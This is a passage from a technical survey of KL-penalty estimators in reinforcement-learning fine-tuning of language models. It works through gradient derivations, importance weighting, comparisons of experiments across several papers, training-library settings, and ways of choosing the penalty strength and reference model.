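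∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇log π(y) + w · (1 − δ) · ∇log π(y) = −w · log δ · ∇log π(y)

where δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). The δ terms cancel, and what remains is the coefficient of k1 in the reward, multiplied by the importance weight. The weight therefore corrects for the outdated sample as well as supplying the score-function term that k3 in the loss lacks.

Even a program that takes one step per batch needs the weight. In code:

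```
logp_old = stop_gradient(logp)   # fresh samples; otherwise use the stored value
w        = exp(logp - logp_old)  # equals 1 here, but has a gradient
loss    += β * w * k3
```

Shah and colleagues note that w · k1 works as well as w · k3 for the token-level penalty. Unlike these, k2 needs only the value of w, not its derivative, because k2 in the loss already has the right coefficient. The table gives the average penalty gradient in the example, where the correct value is 0.222.

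| KL term in the loss | Fresh samples | Samples from (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | −0.200 |
| k2 | 0.222 | 0.350 |
| k3, as in GRPO | 0.300 | 0.525 |
| w · k1, differentiating w | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| w · k2, differentiating w | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| w · k2, with w held constant | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| w · k3, differentiating w | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| w · k3, with w held constant | 0.300 | 0.300 |

### DeepSeek-V3.2

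DeepSeek-AI, the company that introduced GRPO, has since adopted this correction. Its language model technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), multiplies k3 by π/π_old for each token and calls the result an unbiased KL estimate.

DeepSeek-AI objects to the original version mainly because k3 in the loss has a very large gradient for tokens that the policy now produces much less often than the reference does. According to DeepSeek-AI, the resulting noise accumulates, lowers the quality of later samples and makes training unstable. The weight removes this problem. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1, the old policy gave it 0.01 when it wrote the batch, and the current policy gives it 0.001. The original coefficient is 1 − 100 = −99. With the weight, it is 0.1 · log 0.01 ≈ −0.46. This is a good argument for the change, although the description of the method does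 not compare runs with and without it.

The report describes the strength of the penalty only in general terms. Different domains benefited from different values of β, and in mathematics a weak penalty or none sometimes worked better. The training method computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so β keeps its nominal value relative to the reward.

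Three further measures deal with off-policy data directly:

- The program ignores the reward term for a response if its advantage is negative and its average log(π_old/π) per token exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek-AI reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while bad answers that it would no longer write can mislead it. Here π_old comes straight from the generating software, so the test catches numerical mismatch as well as old weights. The KL term stays on for these responses.
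- For mixture-of-experts models, training reuses the modules that the generating software chose for each token. DeepSeek-AI found this crucial for stability.
- When the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, training applies the same exclusions to the current policy. Without them, the two policies would have different sets of possible tokens and the importance weights would be wrong.

In the report, "unbiased" applies to one token at a time. The weight corrects the choice of token t, but the text before it still comes from the old policy. In the earlier example, the policy differs from the reference only after the token D. If the old policy chose D a quarter of the time and the current one chooses it half the time, token weights give the penalty after D half its proper strength. Like any token-level loss, the corrected loss also leaves out each token's effect on later divergences.

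### One weight per token or one per response

Correcting for the whole text requires the probability ratio of the whole response, which is a product over its tokens. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) writes it as

W = Π_t [ π_k(y_t | y_<t)/π_behav(y_t | y_<t) ] · [ π(y_t | y_<t)/π_k(y_t | y_<t) ]

where π_behav is the policy that actually generated the text and π_k is the trainer's own version at the start of the current round. Many PPO programs compute only the second ratio. That covers the updates within the round but leaves out older weights and differences between the two pieces of software.

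Weighting by W makes the gradient exactly right on average, but the noise grows exponentially with response length. If each token's weight varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of W is about 0.3 for 100 tokens, 1.2 for 1,000 and 90 for 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, a typical response has a weight of about 0.01. The average is still 1 because a few responses have enormous weights, but a batch of a few hundred responses may contain none of them.

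This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that clipping the ratio of the whole response is often more stable than clipping token by token. In this example, only about 15% of 1,000-token responses have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so clipping would affect far more of the batch than it does with single tokens.

Weighting each token separately avoids the explosion but introduces a bias. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling* studies an asynchronous update that gives each token its own weight but still counts all later KL terms against it. The update is biased because it credits each token with what the older policy did next rather than what the current policy would do. The paper identifies the policy this update settles on, and proves convergence under stronger assumptions.

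Even token weights can be too noisy, so programs usually limit them. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes two common methods. Truncation replaces w with min(w, c) for some cap c, and masking discards samples whose weight is too large. Both can apply to tokens or to whole responses. In the two-response example, a cap of 1.2 reduces the weight of A from 1.33 to 1.2 and lowers the penalty gradient from 0.222 to 0.214. The change is small here, but it grows with the amount of weight above the cap.

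Truncation needs some care when k3 is in the loss. If a program differentiates min(w, c) · k3, the derivative of the weight is zero for every capped sample. The score-function term disappears again, and those samples fall back to the coefficient 1 − δ, as in GRPO. A safer version treats the capped weight and the log-ratio as constants:

```
coef  = stop_gradient(min(w, c) * (logp - logp_ref))
loss += β * coef * logp
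```

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of loss in their own method, with a more elaborate clipping rule.

A single cap also treats common and rare tokens unequally. Because no probability exceeds 1, a token that had a probability of 0.9 can never have a weight above 1.11, and a cap of 2 affects only tokens that had a probability below 0.5. Killian instead caps the shift in log odds. A limit of 0.5 allows a weight of up to 1.64 for a token with probability 0.01, 1.24 at probability 0.5 and 1.004 at 0.99. This places less of the truncation bias on uncertain tokens. Killian also tested raising very small weights to a minimum, but this lowered accuracy on new problems.

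Limits on individual tokens and limits on whole responses catch different errors. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that a single badly mismatched token can distort an update even when the response as a whole looks normal, while small errors can add up over a response in which no token stands out. It therefore tests filtering tokens first and then whole responses.

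The KL penalty does not replace these corrections. In a test with a policy lag of 12, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) found that adding a weak KL penalty to the reward did not stop training from collapsing.

### A squared penalty that needs no weights

Importance weights are unnecessary if the loss has its minimum at the right policy whoever wrote the samples. The squared log-ratio makes this possible. At the optimum π* of the RLHF objective, the penalised reward

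R(y) = r(y) − β log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

is the same for every response. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, turn this condition into a loss. Let μ be the policy that produced the samples and R̄ the average of R over them. The loss is half the variance of R,

L = ½ E_μ[ (R(y) − R̄)² ], with gradient ∇L = −β E_μ[ (R(y) − R̄) ∇log π(y) ]

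The variance is zero only if R is constant, and π* is the only normalized policy that makes it constant. This holds for any μ that can produce every response the reference can. Expanding the gradient gives an ordinary reward term, the derivative of (β²/2)(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])², and the baseline R̄. On fresh samples, this gradient is proportional to that of the RLHF objective.

In the two-response example with β = 0.721, the policy (0.8, 0.2) is already optimal, so the reward term and the penalty should balance. With unweighted samples from (0.6, 0.4), the reward term pushes towards A with a strength of 0.240, and the penalty pushes back with 0.240. The true gradient is 0.160 for each, so the outdated samples inflate both by the same factor.

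On fresh samples a constant baseline only reduces noise, but with outdated samples the score function no longer averages to zero, so the baseline also changes the average update. Without the baseline R̄, the same update has a net force of −0.132 and pushes the policy away from its optimum.

Tang and Munos state that the squared log-ratio is the only penalty with this property, citing several earlier papers on preference learning and off-policy training. To see why, let the penalty be a function f(ℓ) of the log-ratio ℓ = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Training settles when r(y) − β f′(ℓ) is the same for every response. This gives π* for every possible reward only if f′(ℓ) equals ℓ plus a constant, so f must be ℓ²/2, up to terms that the baseline absorbs. With k3, f′(ℓ) is 1 − e^(−ℓ), and the same argument leads to the optimum for the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), whatever policy generated the samples.

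However, an ordinary GRPO program can't switch to k2 and ignore the weights, because either both terms should be weighted or neither should. GRPO multiplies the reward term by π/π_old, so if the k2 penalty is left unweighted, the two terms no longer share the same distortion. In the example, the weighted reward term has a strength of 0.160 and the unweighted k2 penalty 0.252, which makes the penalty about 1.6 times too strong.

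The result also applies to whole responses, but the loss must then square the sum of the token log-ratios, because summing their squares gives a different optimum. The sum of the log-ratios is noisy for long responses, but its spread grows with the square root of the length if the tokens are independent, whereas the spread of an importance weight grows exponentially. Coverage is a harder limitation, because if μ almost never produces some response, the loss hardly constrains how often the policy produces it.

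*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) gets the same kind of loss by squaring log[π(y)/π*(y)] directly. This requires the normalising constant log Z inside π*, which the variance form replaces with the average R̄. Zhang's least-squares method uses the policy that generated the data as its anchor and takes that policy's probabilities from the generating software. Old weights and numerical mismatch therefore enter the loss inside a logarithm instead of as a multiplier.

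## What the choice of estimator changes in training runs

The gradient formulas predict three effects on training. With δ = π_ref/π, putting k1 = −log δ in the loss should add only noise. Putting k3 = δ − 1 − log δ in the reward can push the policy away from its reference, and putting k3 in the loss should pull it towards a different optimum from the objective's. Experiments with language models support the first two predictions, but the evidence for the third is much less clear. The third matters most in practice because GRPO made it common to put k3 in the loss.

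### k1 and k3 in both placements

Shah and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with a program checking the final answers. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so β kept its nominal value. The current policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt, and the starting model served as the reference. They tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

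The first experiment measured the bias of the gradient in a model small enough for the exact gradient to be calculated. The model generates sequences of 0s and 1s, and the chance of a 1 depends on how many came before. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward gave a gradient with low bias, and k3 in the reward gave the largest bias.

In the language models, using k1 in the loss often made training unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper's text and figure caption conflict on whether it was also unstable at 0.1. Where training stayed stable, the results looked like those of training without a penalty, as the theory predicts.

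Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability, which is plausible at β = 1. If two of five responses are correct, RLOO gives them an advantage of 0.75 and gives the others −0.5. Putting k1 in the loss subtracts β from each, so at β = 1 even the correct responses get a negative weight. At β = 0.05 the change is tiny, yet Llama was unstable there and stable at 0.1. Noise that grows with β doesn't produce that pattern by itself, so chance probably played a part. A numerical mismatch between the generating and training software could also contribute, since k1 in the loss then pushes the policy away from the distribution that produced the samples.

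With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. This is the study's clearest result, and it fits the reversed sign that the formula can produce.

### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

The two remaining versions both trained stably. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues tested Qwen on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also compared the two versions on Llama. They averaged accuracy over 32 sampled answers per question and used three seeds for these final evaluations. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these relative margins:

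| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% with k3 in the loss to 53.1%. Putting k1 in the reward gives the higher average in all four comparisons, but Qwen gains more outside mathematics and Llama gains more within it. The paper's headline claim that the correct gradient helps out-of-distribution performance therefore rests mostly on the Qwen results.

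A shorter experiment trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 and added two more versions with the correct average gradient. One used k1 in both the reward and the loss, and the other used k3 in both. They performed about as well as k1 in the reward alone, and all three beat k3 in the loss alone. The version with k3 in both did best on the science questions, so the k3 formula itself isn't what hurts performance.

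Two possible causes remain. k3 in the loss moves each next-token distribution along the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), whereas k1 in the reward uses the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). k3 in the loss also omits each token's effect on later divergences, which all three of the better versions include. Adding k2 = ½(log δ)² to the loss token by token would separate the two causes, since it corrects the direction but still omits the later terms. Shah and colleagues left k2 out because its value is biased and k1 and k3 are more common.

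They examined the trained policies for an explanation of the difference in scores. The policy trained with k3 in the loss had a lower KL(π_ref‖π), which makes sense because k3 in the loss roughly penalises that quantity. The policy trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy. They concluded that neither measurement directly explains the difference.

Lower entropy might explain part of the higher accuracy, though. The test answers were sampled at temperature 1, where a policy that spreads its probability more widely makes more random mistakes. A policy with lower entropy can therefore have a higher average accuracy without being able to solve more problems. Testing both policies at a low temperature, or counting the problems each solves at least once in many attempts, would help settle this.

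Both versions also did worse as β rose. In a separate test with β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 15,000 problems from CodeIO, where the model reads a piece of code and, without running it, predicts the output from the input or the input from the output. Training without a penalty did best. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

### Asynchronous training

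The penalty was more useful when the samples came from an older policy. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Dr. GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which control how far the generating policy may lag behind the current one. They sampled 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens per prompt and set β to only 0.005.

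Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The same pattern appeared when Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH at level 10, where k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every test.

None of these versions has the exact sequence-level gradient when samples come from an older policy, so training can be stable without it. Even a β of 0.005 can matter when k1 is in the reward, because the divergence is summed over the whole response. A drift of 0.024 nats per token adds up to about 100 nats over 4,096 tokens, which lowers the reward by about 0.5.

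The stabilising effect may depend on the setup. *Stable Asynchrony* reported that a weak KL penalty in the reward did not prevent collapse at a lag of 12. The penalty also doesn't stabilise training with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. When Shah and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 into updates of 256, a milder form of sample reuse, k1 in the reward remained stable and the other two became less stable.

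### k1, k2 and k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues compared all three estimators in the loss, using GRPO on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. They trained on 7,300 mathematics prompts, with 32 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. They made one update per batch, so the samples were fresh. The reward covered both accuracy and format, and β was 0.5, a very strong penalty.

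The table shows average benchmark scores in percent. The general tests are ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams.

| Training | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
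| k3 in loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

In the mathematics experiments, k1 in the loss gave nearly the same scores as no penalty. On the smaller model, the training curves were also almost identical. On the larger model, the k1 run suddenly moved further from the reference late in training than the run without a penalty, although its reward stayed similar. This difference would not be visible from benchmark scores alone, so it is worth checking the measured divergence too.

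Both working penalties roughly halved the 7B model's gain in mathematics accuracy, from 22.4 points without a penalty to 10.6 with k2 and 12.4 with k3. Much of this loss comes from the objective itself. If a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by e² ≈ 7.4. A question that the reference solves 10% of the time then has an optimal success rate of only 45%.

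The general scores need more caution. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 3.5% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options and guessing should give about 25%. A score that far below chance probably means the model isn't giving its answers in the form the test requires. Much of the improvement without a penalty may therefore come from learning the answer format, and a strong penalty holds the model close to a reference that hasn't learned it. The same problem could affect some of Shah and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose untrained baseline they show both with and without a chat template.

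Liu and colleagues prefer k2 because it kept the policy closer to the reference and made rewards less variable, although k3 scored slightly higher in all four columns. These results are consistent because the two were compared at the same β, where k3 restrained the policy less. Finding out which estimator scores higher at a given divergence would require tuning β separately for each and comparing runs that ended equally far from the reference.

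### Near the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos made that kind of comparison by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH and plotting the training reward against KL(π‖π_ref). Training with k3 in the loss and training with the correct gradient produced similar curves, with about the same reward gained per nat of divergence. Raising β increased the reward per nat. With k1 in the loss, the model gained the least reward per nat whatever β was, as one would expect if it were trained without a penalty.

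They attribute the similarity to the policy's small divergence from its reference. The curves they compare come from runs with β = 0.001, where a divergence of 10 nats lowers the objective by only 0.01, so an error in the penalty's gradient is unlikely to change the outcome.

To see what happens far from the reference, one experiment removed the reward and used the KL divergence as the whole objective. In this setup, known as on-policy distillation, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter Llama reference model by minimising the divergence on its own responses. The two models start far apart, and there is no reward to compensate for a bad KL gradient.

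The divergence fell steadily with the correct gradient for each token but barely changed with k3 in the loss. It fell faster when the gradient also included later tokens, and faster still when Tang and Munos reduced the noise, either with a leave-one-out baseline or by dropping the terms from earlier tokens.

The saturation of k3's gradient probably explains much of the failure. The gradient only weakly discourages tokens that the small model strongly overuses, and its large corrections for tokens the model underuses occur only if the model happens to sample them.

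The choice of measure also puts k3 at a disadvantage. Tang and Munos plotted KL(π‖π_ref), but k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), for each next token. It may have reduced that divergence more. Still, KL(π‖π_ref) hardly fell, which matters to anyone who uses k3 in the loss to minimise it.

### Diffusion language models

A third comparison applies the estimators to whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* studies models that start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. Computing the probability of such a model's response takes a lot of compute, so training uses a lower bound on the log probability, typically estimated from two to four random maskings.

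On Sudoku puzzles, using k2 in the loss gave stable training and the highest reward. With k3, the reward stayed low. With k1, it rose at first, then fluctuated sharply and fell to zero midway through training.

k3 fails because it exponentiates the difference between the policy's and the reference's log probabilities. If the estimated log probability of a whole response is 10 nats lower under the policy than under the reference, k3's gradient coefficient is about 22,000 in size, while k2's is only 10. The exponential also magnifies random errors in the estimated log probabilities.

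The average gradient of k1 is zero only with fresh samples and exact probabilities. This method reuses responses with a clipped ratio and uses a lower bound in place of exact probabilities, so the collapse with k1 does not contradict this result. Minimising k1 on reused responses just makes them less likely, and nothing stops their log probability from falling. In the experiment, the estimated KL divergence fell sharply below zero while the gradient grew.

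These results are a strong reason not to compute k3 over whole responses. They are weaker evidence against GRPO, which computes k3 for each token, where δ is usually much closer to 1.

### The gain over DAPO

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on AIME, an American mathematics competition with two 15-problem papers a year. The KL term in their method, RPG, includes the importance weights that GRPO leaves out. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those weights, so they may not be the reason for the improvement.

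The experiments used Qwen3-4B, trained on 13,900 mathematics problems. With responses of up to 4,000 tokens, the best version scored 41.25% on AIME 2025 at the last step, and DAPO scored 35.10%. The gap of about six points is slightly under two of the year's 30 problems, although averaging over 32 attempts makes the scores less noisy than scores from a single attempt.

DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so comparing RPG with it doesn't test a correct KL gradient against a faulty one. RPG also penalises divergence from a regularly updated recent policy instead of the original model. It clips importance weights differently too, with an additional limit for responses that have negative advantages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's stability to the combination of the corrected objective, the truncated weights and the moving reference.

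Comparing two versions of RPG helps narrow this down. The fully differentiable version differentiates the whole loss, while the other treats the weights and penalised rewards as constants and differentiates only log π, as in an ordinary policy gradient. Without clipping, the two have the same gradient. At 4,000 tokens, the fully differentiable versions only roughly matched DAPO, despite having the same KL terms as the second kind. The extra points in that experiment therefore probably come mostly from how the second kind clips its updates.

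The results with responses of up to 8,000 tokens are less clear-cut. The table gives accuracy at the last training step. π_old is the recent policy used as the reference.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| RPG, fully differentiable, KL(π_old‖π) | 59.4% | 47.0% |
| RPG, fully differentiable, KL(π‖π_old) | 45.4% | 52.6% |
| RPG, log π only, KL(π_old‖π) | 59.1% | 48.3% |
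| RPG, log π only, KL(π‖π_old) | 57.1% | 50.7% |

The 52.6% in the fourth row is higher than the 49.4% that the paper lists as that run's best score at any step, so one of the two numbers must be wrong or misplaced. The same run finished nine points below DAPO on AIME 2024.

GRPO performs far worse, but the gap can't be attributed to its weak KL gradient alone, because the experiment gave DAPO and RPG a wider upper clipping range. The RPG runs also used DAPO's filtering of very easy and very hard prompts and its penalty for overlong answers. Measuring the effect of the corrected KL term would require RPG runs that change only that term, either by removing its importance weight or by setting β to zero.

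### Why the results seem to conflict

Shah and colleagues found a clear advantage for the correct gradient, Tang and Munos found almost none with their 8-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues got slightly higher scores with k3. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study held fixed. Tang and Munos compared rewards at the same divergence. The other two studies compared scores after training with the same β, when one policy may have moved further from the reference policy than the other. Two methods can earn the same reward at any given divergence and still score differently because they finish training at different divergences.

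The value of β could even decide which version scores higher. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and treat each response as a single action. Solving for the best policy under each penalty gives these success rates:

| β | Reference's success rate | Optimum with KL(π‖π_ref) | Optimum with k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 100% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45.1% | 58.5% |
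| 0.5 | 50% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

At β = 0.05, the intended penalty allows a higher success rate than k3 in the loss on both questions, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' result at that setting. At β = 0.5, k3 in the loss does better on the hard question and worse on the easier one. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.5 with models that started at 16% to 19% on the mathematics benchmarks, so a small advantage for k3 isn't surprising.

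This explanation is only partial, because real training runs stop before reaching the optimum and apply k3 to tokens. The calculation also predicts a much larger advantage for k3 when the reference almost never succeeds, but on the general tests, where the 1.5B model began at 3.3%, k3 led k2 by only 1.5 points.

Across these studies, correct gradients matter most when the divergence is large and the penalty substantially affects the outcome, as in distillation, and least when β is 0.001 and the policy stays near its reference. Between these extremes, a penalty that restrains the policy less may produce higher scores because the reward is reliable and the run is short. This explanation would be consistent with the CodeIO result and the decline in scores as β rises. It would not apply to a learned reward, where a policy that moves further can also exploit more of the reward model's errors.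 None of these language-model comparisons tested that case.

A difference of one or two points between k2 and k3 could easily change with another seed. Shah and colleagues used three seeds for their final evaluations, while the language-model curves from Tang and Munos and from Liu and colleagues appear to come from single runs. The collapses with k3 in the reward are much more convincing because they happened in two models at four values of β.

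### Settings in training libraries

Shah and colleagues give these exact options for putting k1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings for k1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

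In all three, the estimator and its placement are separate settings. Selecting k1 but leaving the penalty in the loss gives no useful penalty, and selecting k3 and moving the penalty to the reward gives the combination that collapsed in every run on MATH.

Shah and colleagues used verl for their on-policy runs and Prime-RL for the asynchronous ones. Prime-RL appears to have since removed its KL loss term, so repeating the asynchronous runs with k3 in the loss may require an older version or a custom loss. In June 2025, Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct, the training code behind Tulu 3, as projects the gradient errors might affect. Both may have changed their code since.

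A short test can reveal a missing penalty in any library. The policy starts from a fine-tuned model, the original model serves as the reference, every reward is set to zero, and training uses fresh samples. KL(π‖π_ref) should fall if k1 is in the reward, and drift or rise if k1 is in the loss. Putting k3 in the loss also brings the policy back towards the reference, so the test can't distinguish it from k1 in the reward. To identify it, the user has to check whether the code differentiates the k3 term directly and whether it multiplies the term by an importance weight that it also differentiates.

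## Setting the strength, moving the reference or dropping the penalty

Even with a correct gradient, practitioners must still choose the size of β and the reference model. Early RLHF papers tuned β to reach a target divergence. Many recent reasoning recipes set β close to zero, replace the reference during training, or omit the penalty.

### Choosing β

The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough range for β. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of success by exp(1/β). Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which requires a β of at most 1/log 81 ≈ 0.23. There is also a lower bound, because some wrong answers fool the check and get a reward of 1. Suppose the reference can't solve a question but produces such an answer once in a million attempts. Keeping these answers below 1% of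 the optimal policy's output requires a β of at least about 0.11.

This calculation has limited practical use, because training usually stops well short of the optimum and nobody knows the probability of a trick they haven't seen. Teams instead choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it, or they try a few values of β.

The controller comes from Ziegler and colleagues. After each update it measures KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, and computes

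e = clip( (KL(π‖π_ref) − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β(1 + K·e), with K = 0.1

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value they used for vividly descriptive text, and β is 0.1. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, the relative gap is 0.5. The clip cuts it to 0.2, and β becomes 0.1 · 1.02 = 0.102. If the divergence is instead 6.3 nats, the relative gap is 0.05 and β rises to 0.1005.

The clip also makes the controller slow, since doubling β takes 35 updates. This is worse at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. The divergence is then zero, so β shrinks by 2% per update until the divergence gets close to the target. After 100 such updates, β is down to 13% of its initial value, and recovering takes about 100 more updates at the maximum rate.

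A delay like this may explain why PPO's reward began to fall in the middle of training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which used an adaptive β that started at 0.05. The paper attributes the fall to the policy's large divergence, which made the penalty outweigh the reward.

Adaptive control has since become less common. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that TRL deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and that Open Instruct now uses a constant β of 0.05 in the loss. Ziegler and colleagues themselves used constants for summarisation, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Their reward model had a variance of 1 on samples from the reference, so those values at least had a known scale.

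Trying several constants is simple, and sometimes a fairly strong penalty works best. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) used GRPO and a rule-based reward to train a model that judges other models' answers. Among β values of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, the largest was the most stable. When β was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as chat and harmlessness. The search did not go above 0.08, so a larger value might have worked better.

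### True reward against divergence

When the reward is learned, β should depend on how far the policy can move before true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard in place of human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then used PPO to maximise the proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

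With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d( a − b log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gain peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20 nats. At 80 nats it has fallen to 1.10, and at 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

In the PPO runs, changing the size of the reward model changed b but left a roughly constant. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106. A divergence target tuned for one reward model can therefore be far too low or too high for another. Policy size mattered much less, and policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

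Most of these runs had no KL penalty. One experiment varied β, and the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected in theory, because no policy at the same divergence has a higher proxy reward than π*. But the gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. Every run followed the same gold curve, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

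Early stopping, however, requires measuring true quality during the run to detect when it peaks. A penalty that keeps the policy's divergence from the reference near a chosen value makes the stopping time less critical. On this evidence, that is the penalty's only advantage over early stopping, and someone still has to choose the value.

The same curve fits methods that never train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. DPO's loss is derived from the KL-penalised objective, so building the penalty into the method doesn't prevent over-optimisation either.

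Divergence may be only a crude measure of how much a policy has exploited its reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which reaches only 10 nats at n = 60,000. They advise against using KL to compare different methods. This view also fits the findings that gradient regularisation works well without a KL penalty and that a small divergence does not protect true quality when rewards are heavy-tailed.

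### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference hinders training meant to take the policy far from its starting point. A later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes standard RLVR as stalling after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

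Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a recipe at NVIDIA in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy and cleared the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients.

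Extending the first run caused a sharp drop on Codeforces, a programming benchmark. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores improved again. The team reports that scores rose over eight runs by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning to put answers inside the right tags.

None of this shows that the old reference was the problem, because each reset also changed the optimizer, and some also added more responses per prompt. The explanation is also harder to accept because β was only 0.0001. With k3 in the loss, the deduction for a token that the policy has made more likely never exceeds β, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. The penalty matches an advantage of 1 only when the policy has made a token about 10,000 times less likely than it is under the reference.

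A few such tokens could cause the sudden jumps in divergence that the team saw. The reward gradients may also have mostly cancelled on average, so that even a weak, steady pull from the penalty mattered. Otherwise, clearing the optimizer's state seems to explain the recovery better than moving the reference does. A run that reset only one of them would show which was responsible.

Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty, as penalising each update against the latest policy does. If m phases each reach their optimum, they produce the same policy as one phase with β/m. The table shows four such phases in the two-response example, where A earns 1, B earns 0 and β = 0.721.

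| Phase | π(A) at the end | KL from the current reference, nats | KL from the original model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.081 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.024 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.668 |

A training log normally contains the third column. Its values shrink from phase to phase, which looks reassuring even though the policy keeps moving away from the original model. Teams that reset the reference should log the fourth column too.

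### A reference that follows the policy

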